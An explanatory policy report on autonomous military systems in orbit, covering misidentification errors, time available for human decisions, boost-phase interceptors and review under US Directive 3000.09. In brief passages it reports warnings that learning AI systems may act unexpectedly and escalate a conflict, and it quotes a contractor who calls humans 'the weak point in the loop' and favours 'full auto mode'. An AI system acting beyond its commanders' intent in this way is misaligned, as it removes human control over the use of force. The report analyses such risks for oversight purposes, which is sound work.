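# Review and Control of Autonomous Military Systems in Space

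## Autonomous military systems in orbit and the errors at issue

An autonomous military system in orbit is a spacecraft, or a piece of equipment aboard one, that performs a military task without waiting for a human to decide. Tasks range from turning a camera to destroying another state's satellite. Armed forces have relied on satellites for decades to communicate, navigate, gather intelligence and watch for missile launches, and several are now developing weapons to attack satellites and craft to defend them. As software does more of this work, fewer people can catch its mistakes. It could misidentify a repair craft as an attacker, or a civil rocket launch as a missile.

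Most of these systems operate in one of two regions. Low Earth orbit reaches up to about 2,000 kilometres. A satellite there moves at roughly 17,000 miles an hour, circles the planet in about an hour and a half to two hours, and passes over any one ground station for only minutes at a time. Geostationary orbit lies some 36,000 kilometres above the equator. A satellite there circles once for each turn of the Earth, so it stays above the same spot and a single ground station can keep it in view all day. Many communications and missile-warning satellites use this orbit, which is also much easier to watch than the mess of low orbit. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called it "rather simple" by comparison in *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), the transcript of a CSIS panel held in May.

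### Kinds of system

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that a satellite or its users listen to. The effect is reversible because the interference ends when the attacker stops and the target is undamaged. In spoofing, the attacker sends a false signal instead of noise. Samson and Brett (2026) report in *The Counterspace Surge* that Iran spoofed Starlink terminals during protests in January 2026 and briefly cut its own population off from the internet. They also edit the Secure World Foundation's yearly survey of anti-satellite capabilities, the *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), which covers 13 countries. They found that combatants in current wars have used only non-destructive means against space systems.

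Inspector satellites rely on proximity operations, in which one spacecraft deliberately manoeuvres close to another. The United States flies a group of them, called GSSAP, around the geostationary belt, and Samson and Brett list close approaches to three Chinese satellites. An escort or "bodyguard" satellite would stay near a valuable spacecraft to protect it. France, Germany, India and Japan have started programmes or expressed interest, though Samson said at the CSIS panel that she was not clear what the term means in practice. Her survey still counts such satellites as a potential means of attack, because one that can approach an intruder can also approach other spacecraft.

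Some satellites might only protect themselves, by detecting an approaching object and changing orbit without waiting for an order from the ground. Gen. Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, has asked for satellites that can move quickly and often to escape attack. Letting software decide when to move would go beyond that request.

A space-based interceptor is an orbiting weapon meant to destroy missiles in flight. The United States wants them for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, and has awarded at least one contract for prototypes. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in September 2026 that a first operational capability could be ready as early as 2028, according to the Israeli news site Ynet.

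Who controls these weapons depends on their type. Lt. Gen. Rick Zellman, Whiting's deputy, told a symposium in August 2026 that US forces now have policy approval for three kinds of attack: jamming from the ground, "orbital warfare" between spacecraft, and, with the interceptors in mind, fire from space towards the ground. Breaking Defense's *Joint force needs kinetic and non-kinetic weapons for space war* reports from his remarks that Space Command has handed ground-based jamming to other commands and kept control of the rest. Anyone reviewing a jammer therefore has to consider many users in several services.

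### Autonomy in flying and autonomy in using force

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that a human operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon system is an autonomous one whose operator can watch it and stop an engagement. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 uses the same three categories. Nobody approves a supervised weapon's attacks beforehand, and the operator can stop one only with a working radio link and enough time to act.

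The terms "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" describe how a weapon's target is chosen, not how the weapon is steered. A spacecraft that flies itself to within metres of a satellite and then waits for an officer to designate the target would be a semi-autonomous weapon. A truck-mounted jammer that scans for certain signals and jams any it detects would be autonomous, though it steers nothing. Steering and the choice of target are unusually closely linked in orbit. Objects on crossing paths can meet at several kilometres a second, so a spacecraft needs no warhead to destroy another, and the software that guides a careful approach could also guide a collision.

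Learned controllers have begun to fly spacecraft. *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space* (Winget, 2025) reports that a US Naval Research Laboratory team used one to steer a free-flying robot in space on 27 May 2025, and describes this as a first. The Air Force Research Laboratory's press release of 28 July 2026, *AFRL demonstrates neural network control of satellite bus in orbit* (2026), describes a test on a CubeSat, a small standardised satellite. Engineers trained a neural network by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), tested it in simulation and on the ground, then sent it up to the satellite. Within a single orbit and without human intervention, the network controlled which way the satellite pointed. The satellite did not manoeuvre towards another object, and the laboratory mentioned no weapon. The laboratory did not publish a pointing accuracy or a number of trials,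 so an outsider cannot judge how well the controller performed.

The same flight carried two safety systems. A "watchdog" detects when the network nears a situation that nobody has verified, and hands control to a backup. A "guardrail" monitors the vehicle's state and the network's commands, and steps in near a preset safety boundary. Both ran in "shadow mode", recording how they would have responded while the network kept control. The engineers therefore have data on the safeguards' decisions, but have not yet shown either one taking over from a live network in orbit.

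### What is known to be in orbit

On 14 September 2026 Meink told a conference near Washington that the Space Force has "on-orbit space control weapons" that can protect US forces from hostile acts. The United States had never before acknowledged having weapons in space, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). China and Russia objected the next day.

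A space control weapon disrupts, degrades or destroys an adversary's space capabilities, by physical impact or by other means such as jamming. A Space Force spokesman quoted by Ynet defined space control in much the same way and added that such systems can be used for attack as well as defence. Meink's phrase could therefore refer to anything from an orbiting jammer to a craft that rams its target. He would not say which he meant, and he gave no number or launch date. *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons* (Stassis, 2026) reports that when pressed by reporters, he refused to discuss "whether we've tested or not tested or anything else" because he said details would weaken the deterrent. He also did not say how much the weapons do without an operator.

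A day later, Gen. Douglas Schiess, the chief of space operations, said the weapons can defend the force against "space-enabled attacks". The Arms Control Association reads this to mean that the Pentagon might disable another country's satellites when they support fighting on Earth, not just guard its own. That inference rests on a single phrase, but it matters for any safeguard, because using a weapon against "space-enabled attacks" requires a person or a machine to judge which distant satellite is helping whom, while guarding one satellite requires judging only what is happening nearby.

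The announcement and the CubeSat flight do not show, even together, that an autonomous weapon is in orbit. Meink disclosed weapons without saying whether they were autonomous, and the satellite on which the laboratory demonstrated autonomy had no reported weapon.

Two Chinese satellites, SJ-21 and SJ-25, docked and undocked in geostationary orbit during the second half of 2025. Samson and Brett think the satellites probably carried out the first refuelling in that orbit, but China has not confirmed this. In low orbit, commercial trackers watched five Chinese satellites move together less than a kilometre apart. Kari Bingen, who directs the CSIS space programme, believed that two of them came within metres of each other. In February 2025, Russia launched three satellites, Kosmos 2581 to 2583, which later released another object that made close approaches of its own. Britain and France each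 carried out a coordinated proximity operation with an American satellite in 2025.

All this evidence concerns manoeuvring. Bingen inferred that craft flying metres apart must be steering themselves. That is plausible, but it does not show who would order an attack or whether these craft could carry one out. A US general has called the Chinese manoeuvres "dogfighting". Samson objects to the word because satellites circle one another rather than chase like aircraft, and because it implies a warlike purpose that nobody outside China has established.

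### Four kinds of error

Misidentification means misjudging what an object or event is, who is behind it, or what it is meant to do. These three errors have different causes. A fourth error is malfunction, in which the machine does something nobody intended.

Poor tracking can lead to an attack on the wrong object. For decades operators have shared satellite positions as "two-line element sets", two rows of numbers from which anyone can compute where an object will be, provided that it does not manoeuvre. Swope compared this to noting when an airliner left Dulles and in what direction, then assuming that it flies straight until the next radar picks it up. The method worked well enough when about a thousand satellites were active. Samson puts the number now above 15,000, and many of them manoeuvre. After an unannounced engine burn, a satellite is no longer at its predicted position, and a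 tracker may mistake a neighbouring object for it. Armed forces presumably hold better data than the public sets, but Whiting's list of needs for 2029 to 2033 still includes dedicated tracking for engagements. He also urged the whole field to adopt a "target-quality track mindset", which suggests that he does not think it has one yet.

Identifying the wrong actor is a harder error to avoid, because correctly identifying a satellite does not establish who is using it or its data. Iran has obtained satellite imagery from Russia and China, some of it commercial. CNN reported that Russia passed satellite-derived intelligence to Iran before a missile attack on 27 March 2026 that wounded 12 Americans at a base in Saudi Arabia. If that report is right, the satellite's owner was not the state that fired. Similarly, if a satellite were hijacked, its registered owner would not be the one controlling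 it. In a small example on the ground, a hacking group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia urged an attack on ICEYE, a Finnish company that sells radar images to Ukraine, but published a web address that belonged to the European Space Agency. Samson and Brett could not tell whether the group meant to hit the agency or had misunderstood how the two were related. A weapon that relied on an incorrect list of satellite owners could likewise target the wrong party's satellite.

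Specialists disagree mostly about intent. Swope proposes checking whether two satellites are coplanar, not just how close they are. Coplanar satellites have orbits with the same tilt to the equator and the same orientation around the Earth's axis. Changing plane takes a great deal of fuel, and in low orbit an ordinary imaging or broadband satellite has no reason to match the plane of an unrelated satellite. Swope told the CSIS panel that four of five Russian satellites launched in April 2026 had just become coplanar with an ICEYE satellite, and that he found it hard to see this as anything but a threat.

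The test is good for deciding what deserves attention because it shows that someone chose to be there, but it does not show that an attack is coming. Swope went on to wonder whether the Russians were experimenting with radar interference. Swope, who once worked with the CIA, said of intentions that "you're always guessing, essentially". In the refuelling pair, the Chinese craft made a burn that used six years' worth of fuel, by Samson's rough figure. Behaviour that strange would set off almost any alarm, yet the most likely explanation is servicing.

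A malfunction can occur without anyone misjudging the situation. A thruster may stick open, a command may arrive garbled, or a learned controller may meet conditions unlike anything in its training. The laboratory's watchdogs and guardrails address only this kind of error, and would not stop a properly functioning weapon from flying towards the wrong satellite. One side's malfunction can also lead the other side into an error of intent, since a spacecraft that drifts towards a neighbour because of a fault looks, from a distance, much like one sent there deliberately.

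### Why a mistake costs more in orbit

Debris is the most measurable harm. Trackers have catalogued 6,904 pieces from American, Russian, Chinese and Indian anti-satellite tests, and 2,773 of them were still in orbit in the 2026 survey. The Secure World Foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2025) had counted 2,920 still in orbit, so about one piece in twenty came down in a year. In geostationary orbit there is practically no air to drag fragments down. These figures come from deliberate tests, and a jammer that selects the wrong target creates no debris. The potential severity of an error therefore depends heavily on the kind of weapon, which Meink declined to specify.

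A jammed satellite can resume work when the jamming stops, but crews cannot go out to repair one broken in a collision, and investigators cannot collect the wreckage to learn what happened. They have to reconstruct events from tracking data, which few independent parties hold. Samson pointed out that much of the open information comes from the US government or American tracking companies, which readily discuss Russian and Chinese satellites but not American ones. A state accused of an attack, or one trying to prove that its own weapon had failed by accident, would struggle to find a source the other side trusted.

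Some satellites also serve nuclear forces, by warning of missile launches or carrying orders. According to Swope, fear of interfering with these satellites kept both superpowers cautious about satellites in general during the Cold War. He thinks that caution is wearing away as states try out jamming in regional wars and suffer no consequences. He doubts that there is a clear line between nuclear and other satellites, or that the US government would publish a list of those that are off limits. A government that suddenly lost such a satellite would have to decide whether the cause was a fault, a regional conflict or the start of a nuclear attack. It might not feel free to wait for the answer, since attack in orbit is easier than defence and the side that moves first gains, according to *How the U.S., Russia and China Aim to Fight*, an analysis published at Georgetown University.

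## Deciding which actions a spacecraft may take without a human

For each action a military spacecraft can take, its designers must decide whether a person has to order it, may stop it, or only writes the rule for it beforehand. The decision depends on how much time is available and how much harm the action would do if it were a mistake. The available time is easier to work out because it depends mostly on physics.

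### The time budget

Warning time runs from the first detectable sign of a threat to the moment of harm. Sensors use up some of it in detecting the event and working out where it is heading. Messages between the spacecraft and its operators use up more. So does the response itself, since a satellite that fires its thrusters still needs time to drift clear. The remainder is the time to decide:

time to decide = warning time − sensing − communication − action

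If the time left is longer than the chain of command needs to approve an action, a person can approve each one. If it is shorter, an operator may still be able to watch an action and stop it. If it is shorter still, people can only authorise the action in advance, by writing a rule that the spacecraft applies. An armed force has to measure approval time in exercises, because physics does not determine it, and can shorten it by keeping someone with authority on shift and agreeing the options beforehand.

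### Signal delay and the delays that matter

A common argument is that distance alone prevents people from controlling a spacecraft's actions in time. *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, a 2026 article in The Space Review, makes this argument with the example of an American early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit that detects another spacecraft closing in. The satellite has "mere seconds" to dodge or defend itself, while a "massive light-time delay" separates it from its command centre.

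A signal travelling at the speed of light takes 0.12 seconds to cover the 35,786 kilometres from geostationary orbit to the ground, so a report down and an order back take about a quarter of a second. From a satellite passing 500 kilometres overhead, the one-way trip takes less than two thousandths of a second. These delays might bother someone docking two spacecraft by remote control, but they make no practical difference to an officer deciding whether to fire.

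The time a signal takes to travel at the speed of light is only one of the delays the article lists. The others are the time an operator needs to see the threat, analyse the geometry and get approval through the chain of command. Together, those could easily exceed a short deadline, but they depend on how a force is organised, which it can change.

The article's better argument for autonomy is that a satellite can lose contact with the ground and receive no orders. An attacker has good reason to begin by cutting the link through jamming or a cyberattack. Satellites in low orbit also lose contact routinely, and one that passes a ground station once per orbit may wait an hour and a half between contacts. More ground stations and relay satellites shorten these gaps but add cost. Autonomy helps during a lost link only if the satellite has onboard sensors that can detect the threat, because a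 warning from a ground radar has to travel over the same link as an order.

### Attacks on satellites

Spacecraft are usually slow to reach one another, according to Reesman and Wilson (2020) of the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space systems. A satellite 500 kilometres up needs at least four hours to reach a target on the far side of the same orbit, which it does by climbing to a higher, slower orbit and letting the target catch up. Dropping to a lower, faster orbit takes about 18 hours, because the burn must be small enough to keep the satellite out of the atmosphere. In geostationary orbit the same manoeuvre takes days even with large burns, and commercial operators changing position often allow weeks.

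A target is harder to reach if it is in a different orbital plane from the attacker. In 2018 one geostationary satellite arrived in a plane 17 degrees from the intended one, and correcting this used about 40 percent of its lifetime capacity for manoeuvre. Reesman and Wilson therefore expect an attacker in low orbit to launch straight into the target's plane and close in over many days. After the hours needed for tracking and for contacting the satellite, the defender usually still has a day or more, which is enough time for a person to approve any response.

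One of the two exceptions is an attacker that has already matched the target's orbit, because it can sit nearby looking harmless and then strike quickly. At 50 metres a second, it needs about half an hour to cover 100 kilometres, a little over three minutes to cover 10, and 20 seconds to cover one. The Space Review's "mere seconds" are real, but they come at the end of an approach that operators could have watched for days. A human can usefully decide earlier, when the attacker matches the target's orbital plane or crosses an agreed distance.

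The other exception is an attacker whose orbit crosses the target's. It only has to time its arrival at the crossing point, without changing its orbital plane, and its approach can look like a harmless crossing until impact. The last burn that reveals the attack might come within one orbit of impact, which at low altitude leaves about an hour of warning.

All these figures also assume that attackers must conserve fuel. Reesman and Wilson wrote that no orbital "gas station" existed. The Chinese satellites SJ-21 and SJ-25 probably carried out a refuelling in 2025. If so, that assumption is weakening, because an attacker able to refuel could approach faster.

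A missile fired from the ground gives much less warning because it can reach low orbit in under ten minutes. Suppose it takes the full ten, and the satellite dodges with a burn that changes its velocity by 10 metres a second. Missile-warning sensors need about 65 seconds to detect a large liquid-fuelled missile and estimate its path, though this figure comes from missile defence and may not fit an anti-satellite weapon exactly. Five minutes after the burn, the satellite will be about three kilometres from where the attacker expected it, which might be enough, since the warhead carries little fuel for corrections. Subtracting the detection time and those five minutes leaves just under four minutes for communication and decision. A duty officer could approve a prepared manoeuvre in that time, but a committee could not. No one can command the manoeuvre while the satellite is out of contact between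 ground stations.

The same kind of attack on a geostationary satellite can take nearly five hours. Ground controllers are in continuous contact with the satellite, and the same burn made an hour before impact moves it about 36 kilometres. That leaves controllers almost four hours to decide. Anyone who cites missile attack as a reason for automatic evasion in geostationary orbit has to explain why that is too short.

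### Missiles under power

A space-based interceptor has almost no time for a decision if it must hit a missile during the boost phase, while the missile's engine is still burning. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) point out in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that the executive order behind Golden Dome requires this ability "at minimum". In 2003, the *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* described the difficulty as fitting detection, decision, launch and interception into one short window. The study concluded that none of the concepts it examined would be viable for the foreseeable future, according to Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003).

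The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) does the same calculation for two North Korean missiles. Sensors would detect the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 about 30 seconds after launch, and computers would have a firing solution (a prediction good enough to aim at) 15 seconds later. For the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, which burns much longer, the solution would come 65 seconds after launch. Firing as soon as the solution is ready would leave no time to decide whether to fire.

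| Missiles launched together | Earliest shot after launch | Latest interception after launch | Interceptors needed, no decision time | Interceptors needed, 30 seconds to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One solid-fuelled | 45 s | 165 s | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten solid-fuelled | 45 s | 165 s | 16,000 | 36,000 |
| One liquid-fuelled | 65 s | 285 s | 400 | 500 |
| Ten liquid-fuelled | 65 s | 285 s | 4,000 | 5,500 |

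These numbers are minimums because they are based on interceptors that never fail, an enemy that uses no countermeasures, and no defense of Alaska or the northern cities. Defending those places would make the deadlines another 10 to 25 seconds earlier.

Taking 30 seconds longer to decide whether to fire more than doubles the number of interceptors needed against a solid-fuel missile. An interceptor fired at 45 seconds has 120 seconds to fly, while one fired at 75 seconds has 90. The area it can cover depends on the square of the distance it can fly, and part of the flight is spent accelerating. Losing a quarter of the flight time therefore cuts that area by roughly half, so full coverage takes about twice as many interceptors. Against a liquid-fuelled missile, interceptors have longer to fly, so the same delay matters less.

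Allowing 30 seconds for human judgement against one solid-fuelled missile would therefore require 2,000 extra interceptors, which would cost about $40 billion to $65 billion at the study's unit costs. That may be too high, because the unit costs date from 2012 and commercial launch prices have since fallen by a factor of ten or more. The physicists doubt that a weapon needing extreme reliability would capture all of those savings. Still, cheaper launches could let a government afford more interceptors and so have more time to decide. When a government says it has no time for a human decision, that is partly a result of how many interceptors it chose to buy.

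An adversary can remove this extra time, though, by using missiles with shorter boost phases. In the conference talk *The "Golden Dome"*, Lamb (2026) noted that a missile from the nearest Russian base could hit Seattle after boosting for only 150 seconds, and that designers could shorten boost phases further. He estimated that stopping one solid-fuelled missile would require 4,000 interceptors with 30 seconds allowed, slightly more than the 2025 estimate. Stein and colleagues likewise call the defence brittle and easy to circumvent.

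The American Physical Society's definition of decision time includes any time spent checking whether the object is an intercontinental missile, another type of missile or a spoof, refining its trajectory, and resolving doubts about the defence's own condition. A computer also needs evidence to do this. Removing the person saves the person's reaction time, but a system that fires 45 seconds after a solid-fuelled missile is launched has still had only 15 seconds to observe it. The society acknowledges that better sensors and machine learning might gather more information in that time, but nobody has measured how much.

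The same weapon can have much more time to act during midcourse, the 20 to 30 minutes when the missile's warhead coasts through space. The Space Force has asked companies for midcourse interceptors as well as boost-phase ones, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*. An interceptor's permission to fire automatically should therefore apply only to a specific phase of flight, because a general permission would extend an exception made for the first two minutes to the next twenty.

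### The case for and against full automation

People involved in Golden Dome disagree about how much to automate, or at least describe it differently. Marcia Holmes, its deputy director, told a conference in early 2026 that AI would "rapidly present options to decision-makers", which keeps a person in charge. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that Maj. Gen. Mark Piper of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, wants an automated network that responds in milliseconds and no longer depends on decisions at human speed. Milliseconds matter little in boost-phase defence, because an interceptor flying at four kilometres a second loses four kilometres of reach for each second of delay, and the sensors alone take most of a minute.

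Contractors have been blunter. SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025) quotes Patrick Biltgen, who runs space AI at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, as saying that "the human is the weak point in the loop" and that some scenarios may need a "full auto mode", provided that engineers verify and validate it. The article also includes remarks by Rob Mitrevski of L3Harris, who stressed a narrower role for AI in deciding which interceptor should take which target, and in what order. Booz Allen is one of the 12 companies with contracts for interceptor prototypes, so it has a financial interest, though Biltgen may still be right about speed.

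In September 2026, the program's head, Gen. Michael Guetlein, said that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the program and accept that no chain of command could handle thousands of tracks during a large attack. But they ask who adjusts the level of automation, who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens once an adversary learns what triggers a change. Another difficulty is that this approach gives machines the most freedom in a crisis, when a false alarm does the most damage.

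Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend writing the rules in advance and cite Israel's Home Front Command as an example. Its radar detections can trigger a public warning within seconds, without human involvement, under rules that thousands of real launches have tested. This is a good example of automatic warning but a weak one for automatic fire, because a false siren only sends people to a shelter unnecessarily. To stop a North Korean missile, a boost-phase defence would often have to send interceptors, possibly dozens, over China, and those that missed would come down in China or Russia. The American Physical Society concludes that such a system would have to distinguish a threatening launch from other events with very high confidence. Unlike Israel's command, a boost-phase defence would have almost no record of real launches to learn from.

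The case for full automation is stronger when attacks are large, communication links are down and a response is needed within seconds. But little evidence is available in those seconds, and the software's behaviour is also a risk. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega (2025), in *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, warn that AI systems able to learn may act unexpectedly and escalate a conflict that nobody meant to start. They add that there are few chances to train such systems in space and that high-performance processors cannot yet withstand enough radiation.

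A person who has 30 seconds to approve an action is also an imperfect safeguard. They see what the computer displays but have no time to check it, so they may approve the action without judging it. If no better review is possible, it is more honest to call the system autonomous and put the effort into the rule that governs its actions.

There is still time to decide which actions space-based interceptors may take without a human. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* reports that all 12 companies appeared to have passed the first of four tests by August 2026, and that Guetlein said a production decision would wait for the fourth. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* puts the final test, against a missile in flight, in 2029 and possible purchases from 2030.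 The Air Force secretary has suggested an operational capability in 2028, which would be before the final test.

### Ranking actions by the harm of a mistake

The time available limits what a person can do, and human involvement matters more when an action is likely to cause more harm. A spacecraft's main options, from least to most harmful if mistaken, are to record, warn, evade, jam, damage and destroy.

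Recording uses some storage and may leave a sensor pointed the wrong way. A false warning wastes an operator's attention, but a warning that feeds another machine that shoots should be classed with shooting. Jamming is reversible in the hardware, but its consequences may not be, because a commander who loses contact with a missile-warning satellite for ten minutes may do something in that time that nobody can undo. Damage, such as burning out a camera with a laser, is permanent but leaves the satellite in one piece, while destruction also creates debris.

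Evasion is a difficult case because it looks purely defensive, yet an attacker can exploit a satellite that dodges automatically. Reesman and Wilson observe that dodging uses fuel and often takes a satellite off its mission, which may be all the attacker wanted. They describe a burn of about 115 metres a second as a substantial part of a low-orbit satellite's total fuel budget, so a dozen false alarms that each triggered a dodge of 10 metres a second could cripple it without a shot being fired.

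A dodge can also cause a collision. The satellite leaves the path that other operators used in their collision checks, and it may hit a third object or a neighbour that is also dodging. Another state may mistake a sudden burn towards its satellite for the start of an attack, and that satellite might respond automatically. The Center for Space Policy and Strategy (2024), the Aerospace Corporation's think tank, questions whether frequent manoeuvring is the most effective protection and whether orbital physics allows it on the scale that US Space Command has in mind.

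The table below combines rank and time. It is a proposal based on the figures above and does not come from any armed force's rules. "Approve" means the spacecraft acts only after a person agrees, "veto" means it acts unless a person stops it, and "in advance" means people's only role is to write the rule beforehand.

| Action | Hours or days (distant approach; missile aimed at a geostationary satellite) | Minutes (missile aimed at a low satellite; intruder about 10 km away) | Seconds (missile under power; intruder within about 1 km) |
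| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record | In advance | In advance | In advance |
| Warn | In advance | In advance | In advance |
| Evade | Approve | Veto; in advance if the link is down | In advance, using manoeuvres already checked for collisions |
| Jam | Approve | Veto, and only against the approaching weapon | In advance, and only against the approaching weapon |
| Damage | Approve | Approve, or hold fire | Hold fire |
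| Destroy | Approve | Approve, or hold fire | Hold fire, except against a missile under power: in advance, with a veto if the fleet is large enough to allow one |

The hardest entries are those marked "hold fire", because they mean accepting the loss of a satellite when nobody has time to approve destroying whatever threatens it. Missiles are an exception because a city may be at stake. The safety of this exception depends on how well the system can distinguish a missile from a civil launch, which can look similar in its first minute. A government that doubts this ability should remove the exception and accept that its boost-phase interceptors will often go unused.

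### If waiting loses the satellite

Many officers would object to those entries. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega note that a weapon aimed at a satellite in low orbit may leave only minutes to respond, so waiting for a decision from the ground could be disastrous. Hesitation has already killed people in other kinds of defence. In January 2024, a drone struck Tower 22, an American post in Jordan, just as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died. Gopalaswamy and Dant class this as a failure after detection, in which a force has seen the threat but cannot tell what it is or who may act.

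A satellite has no crew, and its owner can prepare to lose it. As Reesman and Wilson stress, collisions and missiles destroy satellites one at a time. A service spread over hundreds of satellites therefore survives the loss of one while a person decides how to respond. Spreading a service this way has also become cheap for some purposes. The American Physical Society cites a plan to build and launch 12,000 Starlink communications satellites for roughly $10 billion, or less than $1 million each. A commander with spares can risk misjudging an approaching spacecraft, but one who depends on a single irreplaceable satellite will want it to shoot first.

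The argument for relying on spare satellites is weaker for the satellites that matter most. Missile warning has long depended on a few expensive spacecraft. Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon is adding a low-orbit tracking network from 2029 and about 30 more tracking satellites in medium orbit by the early 2030s. But congressional auditors have criticised the low-orbit effort for underestimating delays and technical risk. Until the new satellites are in orbit, the pressure to automate protection will be strongest for the existing missile-warning satellites, where a mistaken shot would be most dangerous. Spares also do not protect against jamming or a cyberattack, which can hit many satellites at once.

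A spare satellite cannot make up for a missile that gets through, but a later layer of defence might stop it. If the boost-phase interceptors hold fire on a doubtful launch, midcourse interceptors can still engage the missile over the next 20 to 30 minutes, and people can use that time to look at better data. Lamb objects that midcourse defences face serious countermeasures, especially decoys. The case for automatic fire in the first two minutes therefore depends largely on how much a government distrusts its later defences.

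## United States policy review before development and fielding

Once designers have decided what an American spacecraft may do without a human, Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, determines whether senior officials must approve the design. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Because it is an internal order rather than a law, the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. The directive sets design and testing standards for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but does not ban any. Some autonomous systems also need a senior review, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before development and again before it enters service.

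### Which version applies

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and requires a review of it every year. (The memorandum calls him the Secretary of War because a September 2025 executive order gave the department a second name, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains.) The deadline was 3 September, but no new version had been publicly reported by 4 December. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, so anyone reviewing a weapon should check the department's official list of directives. The 2023 text still applies unless a new version appears there.

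Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, called the changes in the 2023 revision "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. The most useful change clarified how to request a review. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the same outlet that the 2012 text required a review for certain systems without explaining how to get one. The new text named an office to receive requests. It also set up a working group to help with the reviews, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. Human Rights Watch (2023) still judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons.

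### Which weapons need the senior review

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers lethal and non-lethal force, both kinetic (physical impact or blast) and non-kinetic (such as jamming). It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. A satellite that can only dodge therefore needs no approval under this directive, even though a poorly planned dodge can cause a collision. Inspector satellites are harder to classify, because a craft that can fly itself to within metres of another can probably also ram it. Whether it counts as "unarmed" may depend on what the department intends to do with it.

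Within that scope, a weapon needs the senior review unless its intended use falls under one of four exemptions:

- Semi-autonomous use: the weapon is semi-autonomous and has no mode in which it chooses its own targets.
- Defence of crewed sites: an operator-supervised weapon provides local defence against a sudden or massed attack on an installation or platform with people in it. It may engage only materiel, meaning equipment and not people.
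- Defence of uncrewed vehicles: an operator-supervised weapon protects remotely piloted or autonomous "vehicles and/or vessels" that are deployed on operations. Again it may engage only materiel.
- Non-lethal effects: the weapon applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, in accordance with Directive 3000.03E, a separate policy on non-lethal weapons.

All four exemptions depend on how the department intends to use the weapon, not on how often the weapon might misidentify its target or how much harm a mistake would do. An exempt weapon does not need the three signatures, but it must still meet the directive's standards for design and testing and undergo legal review.

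The directive largely leaves programmes to decide whether their weapons need the review. Department guidance must require a programme to document its reasons for claiming an exemption, once before formal development and once before fielding. The working group can advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only when the service or agency concerned asks. No one outside that service or agency has to confirm that an exemption applies, and a programme manager under pressure to deliver has a reason to interpret the exemptions broadly.

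An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially". This matters for satellites because engineers can change their software by radio for years after launch. Retraining a neural network that picks targets could alter a weapon's behaviour more than a visible hardware change would, and programme managers could still describe the retraining as routine maintenance.

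### Who signs and what they must verify

Three officials must all approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces. A weapon also needs three approvals before fielding, but the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

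| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgement | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits on an engagement | The weapon stays within the time and area its commander intends, or else stops or gets further input from an operator | No separate item |
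| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for its use account for it | No separate item, though testing must reflect the consequences of an unintended engagement |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data or use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance, and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
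| Operators | No separate item | Controls are easy to understand, and operators have adequate training |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles | Use will follow those principles |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The list contains no numbers, such as a maximum rate of misidentification, and does not define an appropriate level of human judgement. The research chief's duties include overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive contains none. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. Two careful officials could therefore follow the directive and reach opposite conclusions about the same interceptor.

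Some items on the review list are unusually hard to meet in orbit. A weapon that strays outside its commander's intentions has to stop or consult an operator, so a satellite out of contact has to stop. Rapid reprogramming also needs a radio link, which a satellite in low orbit often lacks. Reviewers should therefore ask for the contact schedule along with the software. They would have to raise debris and escalation themselves, because the list does not mention either by name. Debris fits fairly well under risk to non-targets, but the chance that another government mistakes an accident for an attack is harder to place there.

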